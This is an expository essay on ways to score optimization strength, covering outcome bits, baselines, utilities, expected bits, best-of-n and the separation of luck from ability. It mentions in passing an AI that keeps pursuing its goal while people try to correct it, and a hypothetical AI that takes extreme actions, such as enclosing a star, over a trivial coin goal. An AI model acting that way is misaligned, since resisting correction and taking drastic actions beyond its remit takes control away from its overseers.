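# Measuring Optimization Strength by One Outcome or by Reliability Across Runs

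## What it means to measure how strongly something optimizes

Optimization, in the broad sense that AI safety researchers use, is any process that pushes some part of the world toward states that rank high by some standard. Natural selection does this to animals, and a chess program does it to positions on a board. Some processes push harder than others, and there has been a small literature since 2008 on how to measure this strength, but researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, says that researchers have no accepted formal definition even of an optimizing system, and mostly rely on recognizing one when they see it.

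Two hypothetical autopilots each have to steer a small sailing boat across a bay to a buoy. The first simulates thousands of courses in a computer model of the bay, picks the best one, and replays the rudder movements without observing the water again. One afternoon the wind matched the model, and the boat stopped with its bow touching the buoy. On most other days it has ended up on the rocks. The second autopilot has no model. It checks the buoy's bearing every few seconds and adjusts the rudder, and the boat finishes within a hundred metres of the buoy every day, in any ordinary weather.

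Which of them optimizes more strongly depends on what we measure. On its best day, the first beat what would have happened anyway by a wider margin, but the second gets good results more reliably, which matters more to someone who has to cross the bay tomorrow. Both measures are sensible, and scores of either kind depend on the same few inputs.

### Outcomes and their ranking

Every score needs an outcome space, the set of results that could occur. For the boat, this might be every spot where it could come to rest. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, used the example of a Toyota Corolla, where the outcomes are all the ways to arrange its roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of them is a car. The scorer has some choice in what counts as an outcome. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, uses whole trajectories, so two boats reaching the same spot by different routes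 would count as two different results.

An outcome can be improbable within the space even if nothing steered toward it. Any exact sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of occurring, and Chattopadhyay observes that random noise produces improbable events too. The usual remedy is to add a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. Dovetail's page on *Order-theoretic optimization* gives two requirements: of any two different states, one must rank above the other, and if A ranks below B and B below C, then A must rank below C. (Preferences can also allow ties.) If the second requirement fails, the concept of optimization no longer applies. In biology, for example, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and Yudkowsky declines to call a population cycling through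 these variants an optimizer.

The autopilots' designers wrote down their ranking of outcomes, but for an animal or a trained neural network the scorer has to infer one from behaviour. A careless scorer can make any system look perfect by declaring that whatever happened was the goal. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a test to guard against this. A statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than the statement's own length. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" already predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" would.

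### Utilities

A ranking of outcomes isn't always enough to compare options when their results are uncertain. A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) gives an example with five outcomes, ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One gamble has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the outcomes from A to E are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles average 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble has the higher average. If E stays at 4 but A is worth −1, the first gamble does.

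A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and these numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences are the same on every scale. If the step from D to E is twice the step from C to D, it stays twice as large whatever the units. MacDermott concludes that any measure of optimization is suspect if its value changes when all the utilities are doubled or increased by ten. This rules out measuring optimization by how much utility a system gained.

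Utilities can also matter when no gambles are involved. Suppose a system achieves the second-best of three outcomes. MacDermott argues that this should count for more when the second-best is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, a difference that a ranking alone doesn't capture.

### The baseline

The baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did nothing in particular. It causes more problems than any other part of the measurement.

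Without its autopilot, the boat might drift with a loose rudder, sit at its mooring, or sail with the rudder swinging at random. These are three different baselines, and the same landing at the buoy is more surprising against some than against others. Published proposals also differ in their baselines. Yudkowsky's first version compares the result with a random pick from the outcome space. Chattopadhyay uses the passive dynamics of the physical system. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, start from a prior distribution over states of the world, which an optimizer with zero power leaves unchanged. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists other baselines, including Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can hand any decision to a human, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always does so. The same work warns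 against confusing these baselines with the one in research on side effects, which also compares an AI's behaviour with inaction, but does so to penalize change of any kind rather than to measure how well the agent performed.

One commenter on MacDermott's post argues that finding the correct default distribution is more or less the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the score is only right if the baseline reflects that difference. But the difficulty of getting a taco is close to what the score was supposed to measure. Another reader objects that surprise depends on the observer, so someone who fully understood a system would find nothing surprising and therefore no optimization. Someone replies, correctly, that the baseline describes what one would expect *if no optimizer were present*, so learning how the optimizer works does not change the baseline.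 But the scorer still has to imagine the world without the optimizer, which is easy for an autopilot with an off switch and much harder for natural selection.

If a score depends only on the baseline chance of doing at least as well, then of two boats on the same bay, the one that ends up nearer the buoy never gets the lower score, whichever baseline the scorer picks. The baseline affects only the size of the gap between their scores. When scores are averaged over many runs, the choice of baseline can also change which boat ranks higher, because the ranking then depends on the size of each gap.

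### Why bits

Most of these scores are in bits. Each bit is a halving of probability, so an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit, 1/4 carries two, and 1/1,024 carries ten. Hitting a target with a probability of about one in a million carries twenty.

The logarithm is partly a convenience, because raw probabilities quickly become unreadable. Yudkowsky points out that getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion shuffles, and the logarithm of such a number is short enough to write down.

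The better reason is that bits from independent tasks add. Suppose a system hits a one-in-four target in one task and a one-in-eight target in another, unrelated task. Under the baseline, the probabilities multiply, so the chance of hitting both is one in thirty-two. That is five bits, the sum of two bits for the first task and three for the second. Claude Shannon's theory of information uses the same unit and has the same property, which has encouraged people to look for an equally general measure of optimization. MacDermott hopes to find one but does not.

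Because the measure is logarithmic, going from a one-in-two target to a one-in-four target adds one bit, and so does going from one in a million to one in two million. The number of bits doesn't depend on how useful the improvement was or how much work it took.

The measure does not account for effort. A reader of *Optimization* complained that a measure that ignores time and resources will usually rank exhaustive search, which tries everything, as the best method. Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. Dovetail reserves the term "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the total.

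### Eight states

A small example world has eight possible end states, X0 to X7. Under the baseline, each has probability 1/8. The preference ordering runs from X0, the worst, to X7, the best, and each state's utility equals its number, so X0 has utility 0 and X7 has utility 7.

The even spacing of the utilities is a choice. Utilities of 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 170 would describe the same preferences, because only the zero point and the unit differ. Raising the utility of X7 alone from 7 to 7,000 would change the preferences. The ranking would stay the same, but a small chance of X7 would now be worth more than the certainty of X6. A score that uses only the ranking would be the same in both cases.

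### What a score can apply to

The scorer must also decide what to score, and the options differ mainly in how much of the system's behaviour they include.

| What the scorer looks at | In the eight-state world | Distributional? |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | The state in which a single run ended | No |
| Outcomes of repeated runs | How often each state comes up | Yes |
| A policy | The system's rule for acting, and the results that rule would bring | Yes |
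| A policy across many starting states or environments | How those results change when the run begins elsewhere or the surroundings differ | Yes |

A distributional measure is any score that depends on the whole spread of results across runs, starting conditions or environments. An average counts because, although it is a single number, it is calculated from every result.

Scoring one outcome requires the least information, only an ordering of outcomes, a baseline and the result. It therefore works for things that happened once and can't be rerun, such as the history of life on Earth. But the first autopilot's best afternoon gets the same score whether the result came from skill or favorable weather.

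Repeated runs distinguish the two autopilots, but the scorer must then decide how an occasional X7 compares with a steady X4, and the ordering doesn't determine the answer. Cross and colleagues work with distributions from the start, defining an optimizer as a rule that takes a prior, a target and an amount of power and returns a new distribution over states of the world.

A policy is a rule that says what a system does in each situation it may meet. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores policies. In one of its examples, the utility function gives +1 for obtaining a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise, and the task is to measure how strongly a given policy is directed at the cheese. Yudkowsky had sketched a related measure for plans, based on how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the plan being scored. This measure compares plans instead of outcomes,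 and the scorer must know both the utility function and the probable consequences of each plan.

A policy's excellent results may depend on the one environment where it was tested. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* describes two programs that search for high ground. On a landscape with a single hill, both reach the top, so no score based on that landscape can distinguish them. On a mountain range, one stops at the first small summit while the other goes on to the highest peak. To detect this difference, the scorer has to vary the landscape, which means deciding which landscapes to include and how much weight to give each one. Chattopadhyay describes the best-known measure of this kind, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as an agent's expected reward over a weighted collection of all computable environments.

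### Two starting points

The one-outcome approach goes back to two blog posts that Yudkowsky published in September and October 2008. It scores an outcome by how improbable an equally good one would have been without the optimizer. Yudkowsky knew this was incomplete, noting in the first post that judging a mind on results that depend on chance requires a utility function, and allowing in the second for measuring consequences repeatedly. The main alternative comes from *The ground of optimization*, in which Flint (2020) proposed looking mainly at robustness, meaning whether a system keeps heading for its target when something disturbs it. Flint explicitly contrasts this with Yudkowsky's approach, and most later work leans toward one or the other.

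The choice of measure matters for claims about dangerous AI. *Defining optimization* links the danger to powerful systems' ability to optimize their environment strongly, but "strongly" can mean either producing one extreme outcome or succeeding reliably across runs. An argument that an AI would keep pursuing its goal while people tried to correct it requires reliability, while an argument that a single engineered pathogen would be enough to cause disaster requires only one extreme outcome.

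## Scoring one achieved outcome in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky calculates the score of a single result, or outcome score, in three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the optimizer's preference ordering.
2. Add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved, including that outcome itself.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

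In the eight-state world, only X6 and X7 are at least as good as X6. Together they have a baseline probability of 1/4, so a system that reaches X6 scores 2 bits. X4 and the states above it have half the probability, so X4 scores 1 bit. X7 scores 3 bits, and X0 scores 0 because every state is at least as good. If the scorer counted only the probability of the state reached, and not that of better states, every state, including the worst, would score 3 bits.

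A score of 10 bits means that the baseline would match or beat the result about once in 1,024 tries, for boats and chess programs alike. Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised someone should be if they had assumed there was no optimizer. He accepts that nobody can calculate the exact score for most real problems, but it still provides an ideal to compare practical methods with.

A task's maximum score depends on how improbable its best outcome was beforehand, so an AI can have a large effect on the world and still get a tiny score. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then encloses a star in solar collectors to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. It scores slightly less than one bit, because the coin would have avoided heads about half the time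 anyway.

### Work and ability

Adding bits across separate tasks is convenient when the tasks are different parts of one large job, but oddly, it also doubles the score for doing the same task twice. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that solves a small puzzle with eight equally likely positions and always leaves it in the single best one, which scores 3 bits. If the machine also solves a second scrambled puzzle, it has reached the best of 64 possible pairs of positions and scores 6 bits, even though it is no better at puzzles than before.

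The commenter concludes that the total measures how much optimizing the machine has done, not its ability. Dividing the total by the number of puzzles brings the score back to 3. This division is also the first step toward expected bits, the average score over the outcomes a system would produce.

Yudkowsky had noticed a version of this problem with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the program had to find good moves in every game, so the bits kept accumulating. People who admire a program tend to count all its achievements as the single achievement of writing it.

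Adding up scores also gives credit for luck. In the eight-state world no state scores below zero, and a process that picks states at random averages about 1.09 bits per run. A hundred random runs total about 109 bits, slightly more than 36 perfect runs. This happens because the sum measures how improbable it would be to do at least as well in *every* run, and almost no other series would do that for a given random series. A scorer with a utility function can avoid the problem by ranking each whole series by its total utility. A typical random series then lies near the middle of the ranking and scores about one bit. But the scores of separate runs no longer add. Two runs that both end in X4 have a total utility of 8, which 28 of the 64 possible pairs equal or exceed, so together they score 1.19 bits instead of 2.

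### Padding the outcome space

Suppose a program has to print a non-negative whole number, where smaller is better, and it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of ten billion possible outputs, and the program scores 33 bits if all of them are equally likely. With room for twenty digits, it scores 66 bits. The program does the same trivial thing both times, but its score is higher the second time because the printer can print more numbers that are worse than 0.

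Real search problems have the same feature. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the maximum program size from one gigabyte to ten probably doesn't change how hard the search is, since nobody was going to look among the longest programs. But if every program is equally likely under the baseline, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

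Adding bad options distorts comparisons less than one might expect from these numbers. The table shows how the scores of three results in the eight-state world change when the scorer adds eight more states, with all sixteen equally likely.

| State achieved | Original eight states | With eight worse states added | With eight better states added |
|---|---|---|---|
| X4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
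| X6 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.68 bits |
| X7 | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.83 bits |

Adding the eight worse states raises every score by one bit, so the gap between any two systems stays the same. Only absolute sizes and ratios change, so X7, which used to score three times as much as X4, now scores twice as much. Adding better states pushes all three scores toward zero and shrinks the gaps between them, and in an unbounded space this can continue without limit. If a system prefers larger numbers and produces one million, it scores one bit when the limit is two million and almost nothing when the limit is a trillion.

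The best reply to the printer example is that the score should weight each option by its baseline probability rather than merely count it. If an uncontrolled printer produces random digits, getting a 0 from the twenty-digit printer really is more surprising. If it would never print more than three digits, the extra capacity doesn't change the score. This reply defends scoring against a realistic baseline, but not scoring by counting possible outcomes, which Yudkowsky offers as the simplest way to do the calculation.

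Two tasks from the same discussion raise a harder problem, because the one that takes less work scores more bits. The first task is to output ten million binary digits with no two adjacent digits the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. The second is to output ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. This takes far more work, but many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits.

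Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see the short program. Someone who had to submit random strings to a tester that answers only yes or no would find the alternating string harder to hit than a song. Yudkowsky adds that if having a known solution method meant a task required no optimization, checkers would require none, because a program now plays it perfectly. I think this reply successfully defends the definition.

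The number of bits doesn't measure how hard a task is for any actual solver, because no actual solver works by submitting random strings. Yudkowsky thinks that how impressive a solution looks to people depends on how people search as well as on the number of bits.

### Changing the baseline

An engineer builds a robot to tidy a room, and believes the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. In the home of someone who would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the same robot would score 1 bit for the same work. If the engineer had been certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, the score would have been infinite.

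The score of 11 bits depends on what the engineer believes, which seems strange for a measure of a robot. The engineer could replace those beliefs with an experiment, making the room untidy in the same way each time and recording what happens with and without the robot. This works well for probabilities that aren't too small. But if the engineer leaves the room alone a hundred times and it stays untidy every time, the baseline probability could still be 3%, which would produce that record about one time in twenty. The experiment therefore supports a score of at least about five bits, and confirming eleven would take thousands of trials. High scores nearly always depend on a model of what would have happened, because nobody can observe such rare events often enough to measure their frequency.

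The score also depends on what counts as the same outcome. A tidy room with a robot standing in it can't occur in a world without the robot, so its baseline probability is zero. To get a finite score, the engineer has to describe outcomes coarsely enough to leave the robot out, for example by recording only whether the floor is clear. That's easy for a robot in a room, but it is much less obvious which differences to ignore when a system changes most of its surroundings.

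Yudkowsky points out that people often measure optimization against a baseline that already includes human intelligence. A solution that a person sees without effort seems likely to turn up anyway, so people give it almost no credit, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. In 2008, he thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. Programs that did far better than random noise still found worse solutions than the ones people found obvious.

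The choice of baseline also determines how much of a score reflects the system's circumstances. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far more improbable results than Einstein could, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. Yudkowsky agrees that bits in one arbitrary domain aren't intelligence. A scorer who wants to exclude the effect of the money can use what an ordinary person would do with the same password as the baseline. Most people would log in and take the money, so the idiot's score falls to nearly zero. The original score is still the right one for measuring how much the idiot can now do.

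### What one result reveals about its source

The score describes a single result, but people usually want to know how capable the system behind it is, and a high score doesn't establish that. If each lottery ticket has a one in 16.8 million chance of winning, the winner's result scores 24 bits, even though buying the ticket was a bad bet. The critic who raised this case proposed scoring a system by the worst outcome it reaches over a set of starting states, which would give a lottery player no credit.

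The 24-bit win is strong evidence of cheating, but luck is still the more likely explanation if cheats are rare enough. Suppose one player in 100 million can rig the draw and always wins, and everyone else has an honest ticket. Among 100 million players, there will be one winner who cheated and about six who were lucky, so a winner is honest with a probability of about 6 in 7.

Yudkowsky writes that the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, but a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* disagrees. Bayesian updating compares the probability of the actual result if there was an optimizer with its probability if there wasn't. The outcome score uses only the case without an optimizer, and it uses the probability of the actual result *or anything better*. Critics of p-values in statistics make the same complaint. The reader imagines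 a world where every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result there rules out an optimizer, even though the baseline would do at least as well only once in 1,024 tries.

The reader allows that the score may work as evidence if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose an optimizer is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits. Without an optimizer, the probability of a score near *b* bits halves with each extra bit, so such a score is 2^b / (100 ln 2) times as probable with an optimizer as without one. Each extra bit doubles the evidence for an optimizer, as Yudkowsky wanted. But a 10-bit score is only about 15 times as probable with an optimizer, not 1,024 times, and any score below about six bits is evidence against one.

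### Estimating the number of draws

To learn more from a single result, the scorer needs a model of the source. One suggestion from the discussion of Yudkowsky's score is to treat the source as a selector, which considers many candidates and outputs the best one. In the simplest case, called best-of-n, the selector draws *n* candidates at random from the baseline. The scorer then finds the value of *n* that makes the observed result most likely.

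Let *u* be the result's baseline quantile, which is the share of baseline outcomes that are worse. For a 10-bit result, *u* is 1 − 1/1,024. The best of *n* independent draws falls below *u* only if every draw does, which has probability u^n. Differentiating this gives the likelihood of *n* for a result at exactly *u*:

L(n) = n · u^(n−1)

The logarithm of the likelihood is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Its slope in *n* is 1/n + ln u, so the likelihood peaks at n = −1/ln u. The peak is at about 1,024 draws for the 10-bit result, and at roughly 2^b draws for a result of *b* bits. The outcome score is therefore approximately the base-2 logarithm of the number of random draws that would make the result most likely. A source with a cleverer method could have reached the same result in far fewer tries.

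The estimate is very imprecise. With 100 draws or 4,000 draws, a 10-bit result is still more than a fifth as likely as it is with the best estimate of 1,024. The evidence against pure luck is also weaker than the score suggests. Even 1,024 draws make the result only about 377 times as likely as a single draw does, because the likelihood peaks at about 1,024 divided by *e*.

When there are only a few possible outcomes, the scorer has to use the probability that the best of *n* draws is exactly the state observed. In the eight-state world, the best estimate of *n* is 2 if the outcome is X4 and 5 if it is X6. There is no best estimate for X7, because the chance that the best draw is X7 keeps rising toward certainty as *n* grows. One result therefore isn't enough to tell whether a system that reaches the top of the scale is slightly or vastly stronger than the task required.

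The scorer must also consider who selected the outcome. If 16.8 million people each buy a lottery ticket and a newspaper interviews the winner, the winner's result is the best of 16.8 million draws, even though each player made only one. Similarly, if the first autopilot's designers report only the best of a thousand afternoons, a 10-bit landing is about what a boat with a loose rudder would have produced over the same number of afternoons.

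### When the best result is a bad sign

Under the best-of-n model, a higher result always favours a larger *n* over a smaller one. For ability in general, however, the system with the best result is quite often not the best system. *Why the tails come apart* observes that even when one quantity predicts another well, the extreme cases of the two seldom coincide. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest players are not usually the best. Similarly, the top scorer on a test may be more able than most people who scored lower without being the most able of all.

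In a 2012 model by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, the top performers can be less able *on average* than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains that performance in the model depends on merit and on the strength of reinforcement, meaning how much early success leads to further success. Reinforcement varies much more between performers than merit does, so someone of ordinary merit with a lucky start and strong reinforcement can finish ahead of everyone whose success depended mainly on merit.

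For example, in a game of ten rounds, half of the players are skilled and have a 60% chance of winning each round, while the other half have a 40% chance. Within each group, half of the players get a fresh chance every round, and for the rest the result of the first round repeats in all ten. A player who wins exactly nine rounds must have had fresh chances, and has a 96% probability of being skilled. For a player who wins all ten, the probability is only 60%, because nearly all perfect records belong to players whose first win repeated, and their ten wins contain no more information than one.

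Differences in variability can have a similar effect. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by James March in which many firms compete and each firm's performance varies around its own average. As the number of competitors grows, the firm with the most variable performance becomes increasingly likely to win, whatever its average. Suppose one system's results are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The second is worse on average but about 17 times as likely to produce a result above 4.

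Some evidence from outside models shows this pattern. *A normative theory of luck* reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that had a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place, on average, with their next single. Acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. The same work also cites a study in which people with high but not the highest earnings had the highest average cognitive ability. Both findings fit Denrell and Liu's model, but neither measures reinforcement directly, and the next single's chart position is an imperfect measure of talent.

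Records of success alone may not show whether luck or ability was responsible. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same colour, so early luck affects every later draw. Suppose also that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of drawing red twice from the urn is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two heads from the coin is also 1/3, and the probabilities match for every longer sequence too. No number of such records can therefore distinguish the urn, which has no ability, from the coin, whose bias is something like ability.

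Restarting the process can distinguish a biased coin from an urn, because the coin keeps its bias in a new series of flips, whereas a fresh urn may favor the other outcome. A 2006 experiment by Salganik and colleagues, which Denrell and Liu describe in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, ran the same process several times with music. The researchers set up a website where eight separate groups could listen to and download 48 songs. When the site displayed popular songs at the top, early popularity strongly affected the final ranking. One song that independent raters had judged to be of medium quality finished first in one of the eight groups, so an observer who saw only that group would have overrated it.

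In the 2012 model, an extreme result is a bad sign because it suggests that reinforcement was strong. This argument fails when the observer already knows how strong reinforcement is. In *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu show that middling results can then be the misleading ones. If early luck gives some products a large advantage, a poor product with that advantage ends up with medium sales, slightly above a good product without it. They found this pattern among action and adventure films, where average viewer ratings rise with ticket sales, then fall, then rise again. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas and so have weaker reinforcement, did not show the dip.

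Extreme results can also lose their value as evidence without any reinforcement, if luck is sometimes extreme. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's performance was its skill, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus a luck term that stayed fixed for the firm's life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a distribution with a long tail, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, the share rose at first and then fell back nearly to its starting value of 50%.

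With the long-tailed distribution of luck that Denrell and colleagues used, a performance of 1.6 by a single firm implies a 72% chance of high skill, a performance of 10 implies 55%, and a performance of 100 implies barely more than 50%. One extra point of skill makes almost no difference to the chance of reaching 100, so a firm that gets there has shown only that it was very lucky. With normally distributed luck, a performance of 3 already implies a 92% chance of high skill, and the chance keeps rising as performance increases.

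Denrell and colleagues then changed one assumption by giving every firm a new luck term in each period. The share of skilled firms rose throughout, even with the long-tailed distribution. A firm that survived for many periods had passed many separate tests, which it could do with a series of fairly good results, none of them extreme.

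## Averaging bits over the outcomes a system would produce

The smallest repair to a score that rewards luck is to keep the outcome score but average it over everything the system would do, weighting each outcome by how often it would occur. The result is the system's expected bits:

expected bits = Σ P(x) · (−log₂ B(x))

P(x) is the probability that the system produces outcome x, and B(x) is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x. In the eight-state world, a system that always reaches X6 has 2 expected bits, while one that reaches X6 half the time and X7 half the time has 2.5.

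The commenter who divided the puzzle machine's total by the number of puzzles also proposed this average. The commenter called it optimization power and called the score on a single run optimization pressure. The commenter's second machine always leaves the puzzle in the best or second-best position. In three runs, it reaches the second-best position twice and the best once, scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits. That is a total of 7 bits, or an average of 7/3 bits per run.

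But 7/3 is only the average of those three runs. The machine's expected bits are 2 + *q*, where *q* is its unknown probability of reaching the best position. The commenter suggests that *q* could be as high as 0.9999 and the machine merely unlucky. That is far-fetched, since such a machine would produce these results in about one of every 33 million sets of three runs. But a machine with a *q* of 0.8, and so 2.8 expected bits, would produce them about one time in ten.

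Pressure and power can differ enormously for something that happens only once. The commenter gives the example of a person who has exerted a trillion bits on the world so far. If someone could rerun history from that person's birth, changing a few seemingly irrelevant details, the average might be only a million bits.

The commenter also wonders whether the average adds up across independent tasks, as the outcome score does. It does, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The tasks only need to be independent under the baseline, so this holds even if the system tends to succeed at both together.

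MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* applies the same definition to actions, scoring each action by the average score of the outcomes it might lead to. Moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one never lowers this average. An earlier attempt to formalize Yudkowsky's idea, *mathematical measures of optimization power*, requires this property. It also requires that any rise in expected utility count as positive optimization, but expected bits don't meet that requirement.

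### Mixed outcomes

Stuart Armstrong, who has written several critiques of Yudkowsky's score, asked how the score should treat a system whose result is uncertain. Suppose a system has an even chance of ending in X4, which scores 1 bit, or X7, which scores 3. The average is 2 bits, the same as for a system that always reaches X6.

Now suppose that the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion. The ranking hasn't changed, so the two systems still tie in average bits, even though an even chance of ten trillion is vastly better than a certain 6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, the systems still tie, but the certain X6 is now much better than the even chance of X7. Because the ranking is the same in both cases, no formula that uses only the ranking can get both right.

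MacDermott's three-outcome example showed that a ranking can also mislead when no gamble is involved. In *mathematical measures of optimization power*, a system with the same number of bits looks less impressive if it missed much better options, and more impressive if it avoided much worse ones. Similarly, in *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong sees no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely better.

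Yudkowsky had compared the score to entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty, so Armstrong tried extending it to mixtures of outcomes using the rule for entropy. The entropy of an even mixture of two distinct states is the average of their entropies plus one bit for not knowing which one occurred. For an even mixture of X4 and X7, this rule gives 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same score as getting X7 for certain. That can't be right, because the mixture might produce X4, which is worse than X7.

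Armstrong also considered treating every possible gamble over the eight states as an outcome, with equal weight on each. Getting X7 with certainty is then the best of infinitely many gambles, so its baseline probability is zero and its score is infinite. Averaging now goes badly wrong, because a gamble that gives X7 with a probability of 10^−1000 and X0 otherwise also gets an infinite average, although nearly every other gamble is better.

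A reader replied that the mistake was to keep averaging bits. The scorer can instead rank the gambles by expected utility and score each one by the share of gambles that are at least as good. With utilities from 0 to 7, the even chance of X4 or X7 then scores 8.2 bits and a certain X6 scores 12.3. This order is correct, but only because the gambles were ranked by expected utility. The numbers come from giving all gambles equal weight, which doesn't describe what would happen without the optimizer.

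### Random draws score above zero

With averaging, a random process still scores 1.09 bits per run in the eight-state world. This is the mean of the scores for outcomes X0 to X7, which are 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3 bits.

The average score of a random draw depends on how finely the scorer divides the outcomes. It is 0.5 bits for a fair coin and 1.23 bits for sixteen equally likely states. In the continuous limit, where no two outcomes tie, a random draw has a 1/2 chance of scoring at least one bit, a 1/4 chance of scoring at least two, and so on, which gives an average of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

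The positive score for doing nothing is a problem because a system can improve on that baseline and still score lower. A system that always reaches X4 has a utility of 4, against an average of 3.5 for random draws, but it scores only 1 expected bit, which is less than random draws score. A system that always reaches X0, as a perfect saboteur would, scores zero expected bits.

### Gambles can beat better sure things

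Suppose a system reaches X7 with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in X0. Its expected bits are 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and its expected utility is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. A system that always reaches X6 has only 2.0 expected bits but an expected utility of 6. The first system therefore scores higher on expected bits, even though it ends in the worst state 30% of the time.

This happens because averaging bits treats them as utilities. The step from X6 to X7 adds one bit, as much as the two steps from X4 to X6 together. Averaging bits therefore favors taking risks to reach the top of the ranking. The gamble between X7 and X0 has a higher average in bits than a certain X6 whenever the chance of X7 is above 2/3, but it has a higher expected utility only when that chance is above 6/7.

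Larger outcome spaces make the distortion worse. The best of about a million equally likely states scores 20 bits. A system that reaches it 11% of the time, and the worst state otherwise, averages 2.2 bits, which is more than the 2 bits scored by a system that always lands just inside the top quarter.

Average bits and average utility always rank systems identically in one case, when each extra unit of utility divides the baseline chance of doing at least that well by the same factor. Every unit of utility is then worth the same number of bits. Utilities with this pattern follow an exponential distribution. There's no general reason to expect this, and evenly spaced utilities on eight equally likely states don't have the pattern.

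### Extra reliability earns almost nothing

Averaging over runs doesn't raise the score of the AI that vaporizes a coin to stop it from landing heads. If the agent prevents heads with probability *r*, and the coin would otherwise land heads half the time, the agent's expected score is *r* bits. This can't exceed 1 bit, however extreme the agent's actions are, and an agent that does nothing already averages half a bit.

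Raising *r* from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts failures from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand but adds only 0.0099 bits. For someone who depends on the coin, or on a brake or containment system with similar odds, this could be the agent's most important improvement.

A harder task raises the maximum number of expected bits but leaves the same problem. Suppose the baseline succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so a success counts as 10 bits and a failure as 0. An agent that succeeds half the time has 5 expected bits. Going from 50% to 99% adds 4.9 bits, and eliminating the last failures adds 0.1. Expected bits grow in proportion to the success rate, so an improvement from 99% to 100% counts the same as one from 50% to 51%.

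### Best-of-n

A selector that draws *n* candidates and keeps the best is a useful test case because its expected bits have an exact formula. Engineers use this method with language models. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward function rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one.

Assume that no two outcomes tie, and let *u* again be a result's baseline quantile. The result's score is −log₂(1 − u). For the best of *n* draws, *u* has the probability density n·u^(n−1), the same expression that gave the likelihood of *n* from a single result. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses this density to calculate the average reward from best-of-n, by weighting the reward at each baseline quantile. With the outcome score in place of the reward, the same calculation gives

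expected bits = ∫₀¹ −log₂(1 − u) · n·u^(n−1) du

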